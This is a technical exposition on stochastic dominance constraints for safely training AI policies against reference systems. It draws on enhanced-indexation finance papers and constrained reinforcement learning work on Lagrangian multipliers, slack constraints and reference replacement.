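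The combined reference passes both checks because the bold policy has a higher average than the reference and the cautious policy fails as rarely. But no mix of the two policies achieves both at once, and it takes a fuller test to find that out.

The full test is to drop the reward and train only to minimize the largest violation. For a mix with bold share t, the violations are .05t for serious failures and .05 − .25t for adequate or worse. They are equal at t = 1/6, where both are .0083, and any other share makes one of them larger. The largest violation is therefore always above zero, so the combined reference is infeasible. With Human as the reference, the same calculation gives −.03, at a bold share of 0. A negative result means that some policy dominates the reference, and its size is the largest margin available.

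In *New approximate stochastic dominance approaches for Enhanced Indexation models*, Cesarone and Puerto (2024) use the sign of this minimum to tell whether any portfolio can second-order dominate a stock index. Their problem is a linear program, so the computed minimum is the true one, but neural network training doesn't guarantee this. If a run reaches zero and stays there on fresh tasks, the reference is feasible, and the run's policy is a good starting point for constrained training. A run that stalls above zero may only have a poor optimizer. The developer should also leave the KL penalty out of this run, because otherwise it tests whether a policy *close to the fine-tuned model* can pass.

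A utility function can provide stronger evidence of infeasibility. If every available policy does worse than the reference under some non-decreasing utility function, none of them can first-order dominate it. In the example, one such function assigns −6 to a serious failure, −1 to a poor or adequate result and 0 to a good result. The cautious policy, the bold policy and every mix of them average −.60, while the combined reference averages −.55.

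The developer can use the multipliers from the stalled run to choose which function to try. In this example, they put five times as much weight on serious failures as on adequate-or-worse results, which yields the values above. The developer can then train several policies from different starting points, using the function as an ordinary reward with no constraint. If any of them beats the reference, this function can't show that the reference is infeasible. If they all fall short by about the same amount, the reference is probably infeasible.

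### Fewer levels, or a higher order

The simplest remedy is to enforce the constraint at fewer levels. If the developer drops the requirement on adequate-or-worse results, the cautious policy passes against the combined reference. People who value a good result no more than an adequate one lose nothing. Everyone else loses protection at the top of the scale, and the remaining constraint would also allow a policy that never gave a good result. Dropping the requirement on serious failures instead would also make the problem feasible, but it would let the developer deploy the bold policy on every task. Since either choice removes the conflict, the developer has to decide which requirement to drop by how much harm that would allow.

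Moving to second-order dominance is usually a better trade-off. The cautious policy then passes against both Previous and the Controller. It gives good results less often than Previous, but it has to make up for that with fewer bad results, because second-order dominance still requires an average at least as high. The guarantee no longer covers people who would accept more failures in return for more good results.

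A developer can also use third-order dominance, which is weaker still because it compares average *squared* shortfalls. *Portfolio Choice Based on Third-Degree Stochastic Dominance* builds portfolios that dominate a benchmark in this sense. It reports that, on later data, one of them earned almost seven percentage points a year more than a broad American share index without more downside risk.

However, a higher order doesn't help if the reference fails either of the quick checks. Only serious failures fall below a threshold between 0 and 1, so a policy with more of them than the reference violates the constraint in every order. If the constraint covers all thresholds, every order above the first also requires the policy's average to be at least as high as the reference's.

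The developer can look for better policies instead of weakening the requirement. *Enhanced indexation using both equity assets and index options* (Valle and Beasley, 2025) does the equivalent in finance by letting a portfolio that aims to dominate the S&P 500 hold options on the index as well as shares, and reports clear improvements on later data. In the running example, the developer could use the monitor that passed a tenth of the bold policy's tasks to the Controller. Mixing the monitored bold policy with the cautious policy would cut the smallest achievable violation from .0083 to about .0002.

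### Allowing small violations

Almost stochastic dominance keeps the constraint at every threshold but lets the policy violate each one by a small amount. In the second-order version that Cesarone and Puerto give and credit to Lizyayev and Ruszczyński, the policy's average shortfall below each threshold may exceed the reference's by at most a tolerance τ. Then, for any risk-averse person whose utility rises by at most one unit per point of score, average utility under the policy is at most τ lower than under the reference.

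The condition on the utility function matters because a tolerance that looks negligible in score points may not be negligible in utility. Someone who considers a serious failure four points worse than its score suggests has a utility function that rises by five between 0 and 1, so their loss could be as large as 5τ.

Using the same tolerance at every level has a similar problem. Under first-order dominance, a tolerance of .0083 lets the mix with a bold share of 1/6 pass against the combined reference. That mix gives good results in 49.2 per cent of tasks rather than 50, a difference few customers would notice, but it fails seriously in 1.83 per cent rather than 1, nearly twice as often. The developer can instead set a separate tolerance for each level.

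| Requirement against Previous and Controller | Bold share | Average score | Serious failures | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order, equal tolerance at every level | .17 | 2.37 | .018 | .49 |
| First order, tolerance only for serious failures | .20 | 2.38 | .020 | .50 |
| First order, tolerance only for adequate or worse | 0 | 2.34 | .010 | .45 |
| Second order, no tolerance | 0 | 2.34 | .010 | .45 |

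Each row uses the smallest tolerance that admits any mix. Cesarone and Puerto cite Post and Kopa's complaint that the literature gives little guidance on how large a tolerance should be, and they avoid the question by minimizing the violations instead of fixing a limit. This always produces an answer, but the size of the violation depends on the available policies, and somebody still has to judge whether it is acceptable.

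*Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (2015) relaxes the requirement in another way, requiring agreement only among utility functions in a family built around one that the decision maker names. In its portfolio example, the named function is a square root, the portfolio can hold eight assets, and the benchmark is all Treasury bills. The approach suits a developer who roughly knows how bad each outcome is but does not want to commit to exact numbers.

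### Penalizing the distance

Sometimes a developer wants to get as close as possible to an ideal that nobody expects to reach. Dentcheva and Yi mention the design of radiation therapy as a case where planners may want this. Their method subtracts a penalty from the objective, in proportion to the distance between the policy's outcome distribution and the nearest distribution that second-order dominates the reference:

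maximize E[R(π)] − α D(Z(π), Y).

Here α is the weight on the penalty and D is the distance. This distance is the average gap between results of the same rank when each distribution's results are sorted from worst to best. It is an optimal transport distance, like the one in RAD.

Calculating D seems to require a search through infinitely many distributions, but Dentcheva and Yi find a short formula. Their argument begins by noting that the nearest dominating distribution never has to lower any of the policy's results. If it did, restoring the original result at that rank would bring the distribution closer, and it would still dominate. So D is the average number of points that somebody would have to add to the policy's results to make them dominate. They then prove that this equals the largest violation of the second-order constraint:

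D(Z, Y) = max( 0, max over η of { E[max(η − Z, 0)] − E[max(η − Y, 0)] } ).

D can't be smaller, because adding c points on average lowers the average shortfall at any threshold by at most c. So c must be at least the largest violation.

Dentcheva and Yi show that no more is needed by constructing the nearest distribution. They go through the ranks from the worst upward, keeping a running total of how far the policy is behind the reference. They replace the policy's result with the reference's wherever the total reaches a new high and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

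When Human is the reference, the bold policy and the people both fail seriously in their worst 4 per cent of results. Between 4 and 6 per cent, the people's results are poor but the bold policy's are still serious failures, so the running total rises to .02. Above 6 per cent, the bold policy does at least as well as the people, so the total never exceeds .02. The nearest dominating distribution is therefore the bold policy's with two serious failures in every hundred tasks changed to poor results, and D is .02. This distribution is only a device for the calculation, and there may be no policy that produces it.

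D is also the smallest tolerance τ at which the policy passes the almost-dominance test. A developer can set a tolerance, which fixes the size of the violation, and then measure the effect on the average score. Alternatively, the developer can set a penalty weight, which fixes how much average score to give up for a smaller violation, and then measure the violation that results.

Because the distance is measured in points of score, it can hide rare failures. The bold policy fails seriously 1.5 times as often as people do, but its distance from dominating Human is only 0.02 points. If a serious failure scored −10 instead of 0, the distance would be 0.22 points.

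### How heavy the penalty must be

When the reference is feasible, the developer would like the penalty to lead to the same policy as the constraint. With Human as the reference, the penalized objective in the example is

2.34 + .20t − α max(.05t − .03, 0).

Each .1 increase in the bold policy's share beyond .6 adds .02 to the average score and .005α to the penalty. If α is below 4, the developer deploys the bold policy on every task, and if α is above 4, the share stops at .6, as it does under the constraint. The threshold of 4 is the constraint's multiplier. A penalty that gives exactly the constrained solution at a finite weight is called an exact penalty.

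Dentcheva and Yi state that for convex problems with a feasible reference, the penalty is exact once α is at least the Lipschitz constant of the objective, the fastest rate at which the objective can change with the decision. That constant appears to be too small in general. They cite a theorem by Clarke that applies to a penalty on the distance between decisions, but their penalty is on the distance between outcome distributions.

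For example, suppose a decision x between 0 and 1 adds x to the objective and produces a constrained outcome of −x/10 for certain, while the reference's outcome is always 0. Only x = 0 dominates the reference. The objective's Lipschitz constant is 1, but the distance from dominance is only x/10, so x = 1 is the best choice for any penalty weight below 10.

In practice the developer doesn't need to know the constant, because Dentcheva and Yi also suggest raising the weight whenever a violation remains. If the reference is feasible, the weight eventually becomes large enough to remove the violation. If it is infeasible, the violation settles at its smallest possible value, so the procedure also tests feasibility. Their algorithm replaces the objective and the distance with straight-line approximations and solves a series of linear programs, adding a new line at each solution. For a neural network,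 the developer would have to use ordinary gradient training, and the convergence proof would not apply.

### The emergency-relief experiments

Dentcheva and Yi tested the method on a simulated relief operation. Two centres send supplies to three areas before anyone knows how much each area will need or which routes will be intact. Each route fails with probability .3, and a failed route delivers only half the value of its shipment. Every unit of unmet need adds to the cost. They calculated the total cost of each plan in 2,700 combinations of demand and route failures. Because the outcome is a cost, the violation at each threshold is the plan's average excess cost above that threshold minus the benchmark's.

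In the first series, they built a benchmark that some plan could dominate.

| Penalty weight | Expected cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,837.33 | 20.00 |
| 5 | 2,867.64 | 6.58 |
| 15 | 2,894.44 | 1.70 |
| 50 | 2,948.00 | 0 |
| Benchmark | 3,062.56 | 0 |

Full dominance raises the expected cost by 111, or about 4 per cent, and the plan is still cheaper on average than the benchmark. The increase per unit of distance removed grows steeply, from about 2.3 over the first 13 units to about 5.5 over the next 5 and about 31.5 over the last 1.70. Removing the last tenth of the distance accounts for almost half of the extra cost.

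A planner might reasonably stop at a weight of 15, but should first check whether the remaining 1.70 comes from a small excess in many scenarios or an extra 170 in one scenario out of a hundred.

The second series used a benchmark that no plan could dominate.

| Penalty weight | Expected cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,837.33 | 79.69 |
| 0.5 | 2,839.64 | 71.72 |
| 1 | 2,842.67 | 67.43 |
| 5 | 2,923.03 | 45.21 |
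| Benchmark | 2,877.82 | 0 |

Dentcheva and Yi say they made this benchmark from the costs of the plan with the lowest expected cost, by moving the above-average costs closer to the average. That can only lower the average, but the benchmark's reported average is 40 higher than that plan's, so the description and the figure can't both be right.

The discrepancy matters because the two versions are infeasible for different reasons. If the description is right, the benchmark has a lower average cost than any possible plan, so comparing averages would have ruled it out whatever the planner's attitude to risk. If the figure is right, some plans can match the benchmark's average cost, but none can also match its protection against high costs.

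The reported distances fit the figure, so the description is probably wrong. A plan's distance is at least the gap between its average cost and the benchmark's. With a weight of 5, that gap is 2,923.03 − 2,877.82 = 45.21, exactly the reported distance. If the benchmark averaged less than 2,837, the distance would be above 85.

On that reading, the cheapest plan's distance of 79.69 comes entirely from its high-cost outcomes, since its average is better than the benchmark's. By a weight of 5, the plan includes so much protection that its average has become the largest violation. The table ends at that weight, so 45.21 may not be the smallest distance any plan can reach.

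### The portfolio nearest to an index

Fund managers face the same problem in enhanced indexation, where they try to beat a stock index. Valle, Beasley and Meade (2024), in *Subset second-order stochastic dominance for enhanced indexation*, trace one approach to a 2006 model by Roman and others that finds a portfolio dominating the index if one exists, and otherwise the portfolio whose return distribution comes closest. *Portfolio optimisation models and properties of return distributions* describes how to steer such a search by setting a target level for each of many objectives.

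Later versions minimize the largest gap between the portfolio and the index. Cesarone and Puerto note that two ways of measuring the gap lead to different portfolios. One compares the CVaR of the worst fraction p of returns, for each p. The other multiplies the CVaR by p before comparing, and its largest gap is the distance D.

In the running example, the two measures of closeness favour different policies. With the best of three people's attempts as the reference, D is .44 for the cautious policy and .24 for the bold one, because the largest violation is in the average score. A developer who penalized D would move towards the bold policy, however heavy the penalty, even though it has six times as many serious failures. The largest gap in CVaR is 1.19 for the cautious policy, at its worst 1 per cent of results, and 1.87 for the bold one, at its worst 6 per cent. A developer who worries about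 rare failures should use CVaR when no policy can dominate the reference.

The effect can reverse when the reference is easy to beat. The optimizer then increases the portfolio's smallest lead over the index, and measuring leads in CVaR makes the lead in average return more likely to be the smallest. Valle and colleagues say that CVaR scaling gives more importance to good returns, and that earlier studies found it tends to raise returns without necessarily lowering risk.

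Coming closest to dominating an index in past data is only weak evidence of how a portfolio will perform in the future. Cesarone and Puerto rebuilt their portfolios every 20 trading days using the previous 125 days of data on British and American shares and a set of American industry portfolios. They minimized the sum of the largest 5 or 10 per cent of gaps, which did slightly better than minimizing only the largest gap. The resulting portfolios had significantly better risk-adjusted returns than the benchmark on the FTSE 100 and the industry portfolios, but not on the Nasdaq 100 or the S&P 500.

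### Several references at once

The method that combined Previous and the Controller works for any list of references under first-order dominance. Taking the lowest cumulative probability at each value always gives a distribution, so one combined reference can replace the whole list. This combined reference may be better than every reference on the list, so two references that are each feasible alone can be infeasible together.

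For a policy to dominate every reference on a list in the second order, its average shortfall at each threshold must be no larger than the smallest of the references' shortfalls. These smallest shortfalls may not belong to any distribution, because a distribution's shortfall is a convex function of the threshold and the smaller of two convex functions need not be convex. In the tail form, each reference has a value for every fraction p, equal to p times the average of its worst p of outcomes. These values are convex in p, and the larger of two convex functions is always convex, so the largest values at each p do describe a distribution. Dominating that distribution is the same as dominating every reference.

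| Distribution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, first order | .01 | .09 | .40 | .50 | 2.39 |
| Combined, second order | .01 | .09 | .47 | .43 | 2.32 |
| Half Previous, half Controller | .02 | .105 | .60 | .275 | 2.13 |
| Cautious policy | .01 | .09 | .45 | .45 | 2.34 |

The second-order combination has the Controller's rate of serious failure and the previous version's average. The cautious policy dominates it but not the first-order combination, which requires more good results.

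The third row is a mixture, the distribution when half the tasks go to the previous version and half to the Controller. A policy that dominates both references also dominates their mixture, because the mixture's cumulative probabilities are averages of theirs. But a policy can dominate the mixture without dominating both references. A bold share of .2 dominates the mixture under either order of dominance and raises the average to 2.38, but it fails seriously twice as often as the Controller. The mixture is the right standard if the new system will take over work that the two now share. If the Controller handles the dangerous tasks, its failure rate on those tasks may be the one that matters, and averaging it with the previous version's would hide a decline.

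Valle and colleagues keep such groups separate. They divide the S&P 500 into its 11 economic sectors and look for a portfolio whose holdings in each sector dominate that sector's index, while also comparing the whole portfolio with the whole market. They maximize the smallest lead across these comparisons, weighted by sector size. This lead can be negative, so the method returns a portfolio even when full dominance is impossible.

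Valle and colleagues rebuilt the portfolio 60 times between the end of 2018 and the end of 2023. With the CVaR scaling, one dollar grew to $1.93, compared with $1.90 for the index and $1.86 for a portfolio with the same limits on sector size that was compared only with the whole market. Without the scaling, the sector method reached only $1.57. They ignored trading costs, and a lead of three cents over the index in five years is weak evidence that the scaled method is better. The sector comparisons did spread the investment more widely, with an average of 65 shares against 19 in the other portfolios. A developer could similarly use a separate reference for each kind of task, so that a policy can't make up for failures on one kind with successes on another.

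*Stochastic Bounds for Reference Sets in Portfolio Analysis* uses a set of alternatives as the reference and looks for a portfolio that dominates all of them, or comes as close as possible. In its two applications, rotating between industries and combining index options, the method performed better with a set than with a single benchmark.

If a list is still infeasible after the developer drops every reference that another member dominates, the developer can identify which of the remaining references conflict by rerunning the feasibility test, leaving out a different one each time.

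## Noticing that the constraint no longer binds, and replacing the reference

A developer will usually notice an infeasible reference, because the multiplier keeps rising and the candidate keeps failing its test. A reference that has become too easy is harder to notice, because the candidate passes both before and after the constraint stops having any effect.

In the running example, the developer who uses Fine-tuned as the reference deploys the bold policy on every task. That policy fails seriously in 6 per cent of tasks, while the constraint allows 10. Suppose further training, which now follows reward alone, finds a reckless policy that scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities .10, .02, .06 and .82. Its average score is 2.60, compared with 2.54 for the bold policy, so the optimizer selects it. The reckless policy also dominates Fine-tuned, so it satisfies the constraint even though serious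 failures have risen from 6 to 10 per cent.

The table shows how far each policy's cumulative probability lies below Fine-tuned's.

| Policy | Serious failure | Poor or worse | Adequate or worse | Lead in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | .09 | .30 | .25 | .64 |
| Bold | .04 | .30 | .50 | .84 |
| Reckless | 0 | .28 | .62 | .90 |

On this scale, the lead in average score is the sum of the three gaps. The lead grows from row to row while the gap at serious failure shrinks to zero, so a developer who tracked only the lead would think the policy was pulling further ahead of the reference.

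### How the multiplier moves

Constrained reinforcement learning commonly adjusts the multiplier λ after each round of training by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + s(C − d)),

where C is the policy's measured cost, d is the limit and s is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint, which rises while the policy is over the limit and can fall once it is safely under. The rule stops at zero because a negative price would reward the policy for failing. A dominance constraint has one such price for each level, and together they form the utility function described earlier.

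Suppose the developer uses Human as the reference and tracks only serious failures, so d is .04. When the multiplier is 4, the penalty for extra failures cancels the gain from a larger bold share. Each round, training raises the bold share by .2 if the multiplier is below 4 and lowers it by .2 if the multiplier is above 4. The multiplier then changes by 100 times the violation. If the bold share and multiplier both start at 0, training enters an eight-round cycle by round 11.

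| Round | Bold share | Serious failures | Multiplier after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | .4 | .03 | 2 |
| 12 | .6 | .04 | 2 |
| 13 | .8 | .05 | 3 |
| 14 | 1 | .06 | 5 |
| 15 | .8 | .05 | 6 |
| 16 | .6 | .04 | 6 |
| 17 | .4 | .03 | 5 |
| 18 | .2 | .02 | 3 |

Over the cycle, the bold share averages .6 and the multiplier averages 4, both correct. But the policy breaks the limit in three rounds out of eight, and a developer who stops at an arbitrary round may deploy a policy with a failure rate anywhere from 2 to 6 per cent.

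The cause is delay, because the multiplier adds up past violations. The policy has been over the limit since round 13, but the multiplier has only just passed 4 in round 14, and in round 17 it is still penalizing a policy that is already safe. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identified this update rule as what control engineers call integral control, and added terms that respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes a cycle of too little penalty followed by overshoot to the lag, and adds a quadratic penalty on violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead estimates the disturbance from the cost signal and compensates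 for it during training.

In the example, adding 200 times the current violation to the multiplier ends the cycle. Training overshoots once, reaches a bold share of .6 in the seventh round and stays there. The results are less clear-cut in real training. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found on simulated navigation tasks that the extra terms can reduce oscillation but need careful tuning and don't consistently beat the plain rule.

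A constant weight avoids the delay. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies one to language models through a penalty on average cost above the threshold. In the example, the weight would have to be above 4. The penalty is exactly zero below the threshold, so this method also stops having an effect when the limit becomes easy to meet.

Suppose training has settled at a bold share of .6 and a multiplier of 4. Further training then cuts the bold policy's serious failures from 6 to 3 per cent by turning the other three percentage points into poor results, so the bold policy now dominates Human on its own. Under the same rule, the bold share climbs to 1 and the multiplier falls from 4 to 2.6, 1.6, .6 and 0 in four rounds. Serious failures can then rise from 3 to 4 per cent, and nothing in training will oppose the increase. If they rise to 5 per cent, the multiplier grows from zero by only one point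 per round.

With Fine-tuned as the reference, the multiplier starts at zero and stays there, because even the original bold policy is four points under the limit.

### Measured multipliers

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) plots a falling multiplier for agents that adapt to a new task from their own history, with no further training. The agent lowers the probability of each action according to the multiplier times the action's predicted cost. After every episode, the multiplier rises or falls with the difference between the episode's cost and a budget. The constraint covers average cost, not a distribution, and has no reference policy.

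On the training tasks, the multiplier peaked on average at .25 to .46 of its permitted maximum. It peaked within the first three episodes in the four simulated navigation and running environments, and around the tenth in a grid world. It then declined slowly. Kwon and colleagues don't report that it reached zero. Their curves average three training runs, so a slow decline could hide some deployments in which the multiplier was already zero and others in which it was still high.

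Chittepu and colleagues adjust their multiplier during training against a fixed fine-tuned model, but they don't report how the multiplier changed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the constraint was still binding at the end of training, when every variant was far ahead of that model.

Spoor and colleagues measured how much a constraint matters at different limits. On each task, they trained with 25 fixed multipliers, ten runs for each, and plotted average return against average cost. The slope of the curve is the return gained per unit of extra cost allowed, and the multiplier should settle at that value. In one task the slope was steep up to a cost of about 20 and shallow beyond it, so a limit well above 20 would be close to slack. In another it was steep below 25 and shallower from 25 to 300, and the constraint became restrictive again above 300. A constraint that hardly matters at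 one limit may therefore matter at a looser one as well as at a tighter one.

### Four checks

For every release, the developer should record the gap between the reference's cumulative probability and the policy's at each level, along with the gap's sampling error. For the bold policy against Fine-tuned, with 1,000 tasks each, the gap at serious failure is .04 with a standard error of about .012. A change of one percentage point is rarely detectable in a single release, but a steady decline can be visible over several.

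The first-order solver from Dai and colleagues produces part of this record during training, because it has to find the levels at which the current sample violates the constraint. The developer can log how often each level appears, but should allow for sampling noise, which can make a slack constraint look active. In batches of 50 tasks, for example, the bold policy will have more serious failures than Fine-tuned about one time in six, although its true rate of serious failure is four points lower.

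One reading of the multiplier isn't enough, since a cycling multiplier may be anywhere between its trough and its peak. Its average over the last stretch of training, taken separately for each level, is more informative. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for automated driving, gives each state its own multiplier. It interprets zero to mean that the state is safely inside the constraint, and a finite value to mean that the state is on the boundary. It treats a value above a set threshold as infinite, meaning that no safe option exists.

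In theory, a positive multiplier means that the policy sits exactly at the limit, but in practice it is weaker evidence. Spoor and colleagues report a task with a cost limit of 25 in which training at the supposedly optimal fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 4.75. A multiplier that started high may also not have had time to fall. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a toolkit for safe reinforcement learning, notes that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can leave the agent with a low reward. In language-model training, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) estimates the cost with a moving average, which adds delay, and divides the reward and cost losses by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, so a logged multiplier of 4 gives cost four fifths of the total weight.

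A positive multiplier can also have little effect. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed agent history, raising their multiplier lowers the expected predicted cost at a rate equal to the variance of predicted cost across the agent's actions. The multiplier therefore has no effect when the cost model predicts the same cost for every action.

Retraining without the constraint directly tests whether it binds, because a constraint binds if removing it would change the policy chosen. In the example, removing it changes nothing when the reference is Fine-tuned, but raises the bold share from .6 to 1 when the reference is Human.

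Kwon and colleagues could do this without retraining, because their multiplier acts while the agent is running and they could simply set it to zero. With the multiplier on, average cost was lower in four of five environments but higher in the fifth, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Their method had a lower average cost in Ant than an earlier method without a multiplier, but the comparison showed that this reduction was already there with the multiplier at zero. A developer who had compared only the two methods would have wrongly credited the constraint with the reduction.

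If a constraint was applied during training, setting its multiplier to zero at the end doesn't show whether it mattered, because it has already influenced the weights. The developer can continue training from the final checkpoint with the multiplier held at zero to see whether the constraint still matters, or retrain from the beginning without it to see whether it ever did. These tests can give different answers if the constraint affected early training and later stopped binding. Both need several runs. In Ant, the model with its multiplier at zero and the earlier method had the same training loss for their policies, but their average returns differed by 61.9, which Kwon and colleagues say could be variation between training runs.

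The developer can keep a stronger reference that training never uses and test each candidate against it. With Fine-tuned in the constraint and Human in reserve, the bold policy passes against Fine-tuned but fails against Human, because 6 per cent of its outcomes are serious failures, compared with 4 per cent of Human's. If a policy passes against both references, the constraint may be slack because the policy is good, but if it passes only against the weaker one, that reference is too easy. A developer who repeatedly picks whichever candidate does best against the reserve is in effect training on it, and will then need a new one.

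### Keeping the constraint active

The simplest fix is to keep the reference and require a margin. With Fine-tuned as the reference, a margin of .06 at serious failure sets the limit at .04, the same as Human's, and lowers the bold share to .6. The choice of reference then matters little, because the strictness comes from the margin, as it did in Chittepu and colleagues' experiment. If the bold policy's failure rate later falls to 3 per cent, the constraint stops binding again.

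A growing margin can keep pace with improvement. Suppose the developer starts with a margin of zero and raises it by .01 at every release. The first four increases change nothing, because the bold policy fails in only 6 per cent of tasks. Each increase from the fifth to the ninth lowers the bold policy's share by .2 and the average score by .04. The tenth sets the limit at zero, which no available policy can meet. A schedule fixed in advance therefore needs a rule for when to stop, which can be based on the smallest achievable violation.

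Training can also apply pressure before the policy reaches the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this with a logarithmic barrier, a term in the objective that pushes the policy back harder as its gap to the limit shrinks. The barrier is meant to keep every policy run during training, including the exploratory ones, within the limits. The algorithm has to infer the gap from noisy human judgements of whether responses are safe. In the running example, suppose the barrier is .2 × log(gap), where the gap is Fine-tuned's serious failure rate of 10 per cent minus the policy's. The weight on a serious failure is then .2 divided by the gap. For the bold policy that is 5, which is above 4, so the bold share falls until the gap is .05, at a share of .8. The ordinary multiplier would be zero throughout. The result depends on the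 developer's choice of .2, and with .1 the bold share would stay at 1.

### Replacing the reference on a schedule

A new reference restores the pressure without an arbitrary margin, provided that the developer fixes the rules before the old one goes slack. Four seem worth writing down:

1. The trigger, for example a multiplier that stays at zero through the last quarter of training for two releases in a row.
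2. The successor, which should dominate the old reference in the order that the constraint uses, so that earlier guarantees carry over.
3. The measurement, with both references run on the same fresh tasks.
4. The treatment of the version in service, which may fail against the new reference.

Human meets the second rule as a replacement for Fine-tuned, and Previous meets it as a replacement for Human. The Controller can replace Fine-tuned only if the constraint is second-order.

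The new reference should come from outside the training run in which the constraint stopped binding. The bold policy also meets the rule and is already in service. Replacing Fine-tuned with it appears to tighten the constraint, because the reference's rate of serious failures falls from 10 per cent to 6. But training reached 6 per cent when the constraint had no effect, so making the bold policy the reference would make that rate the standard. With a tolerance, later versions could exceed it.

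A developer may be tempted to delay the replacement because moving from Fine-tuned to Human lowers the average score from 2.54 to 2.46. Customers would see fewer good results, and the new system would look worse on every chart of average quality.

### A floor beside a moving reference

The developer can also use two references, the previous version and a floor. The previous version changes at every release and keeps the standard close to what users already have. The floor never moves, like the fixed Human reference that stopped the drift in the example after six updates. Over the first five of those updates, the gap between the policy's serious failure rate and the floor's 4 per cent shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.5.

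The floor was slack for five of those updates, which was not a fault. Spoor and colleagues repeat an observation from earlier work that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that once a system meets the threshold, further improvement doesn't make it any safer. A floor marks a level that the developer never wants to reach, so the multiplier is normally zero. The useful signal is the trend in the gap, since a gap of .030 that shrinks by .005 at each release leaves six releases in which to act. A slack constraint is also less serious with a moving reference than with a fixed one, because the next release replaces the reference.

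The floor should cover only the levels on which nobody expects to compromise. A floor on all of Human's levels would rule out an emergency switch to the Controller, because the Controller gives too few good results to meet it. A floor on the bottom two levels would allow the switch. The developer can allow exceptions to the moving reference with a written reason, for instance to return to the cautious policy, but none to the floor.

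A check that always passes may also be broken, so at each release the developer should confirm that Fine-tuned still fails the floor's test. The floor's multiplier is usually zero, so if training crosses the floor, the penalty will be small for several rounds. The developer therefore needs to run the test before release as well as keep the constraint in training.

The arrangements differ in who can weaken them.

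| Arrangement | Who can loosen it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference with a margin | Whoever sets the margin | The margin and the reason for it; the reference's counts and task pool |
| Growing margin | Whoever runs the schedule, by skipping an increase | The schedule, written in advance, and every skipped step |
| Scheduled replacement | Whoever picks the date and the successor | Both references' results on the same tasks, and the candidate's result against each |
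| Floor and moving reference | The release team, for the moving reference; for the floor, only someone whose release doesn't depend on it | Every exception; the floor's original responses and scores; the gap to the floor at each release |

Changing the measurements can loosen a constraint even if its rules stay the same. Suppose the developer measures people again on a harder batch of tasks, finds serious failures in 5 per cent, and updates the floor, but keeps testing candidates on the ordinary tasks. The floor then admits a bold share of .8, up from .6. Whenever the developer reruns or rescores the floor, it should also rerun or rescore the candidates, on the same tasks and with the same graders.
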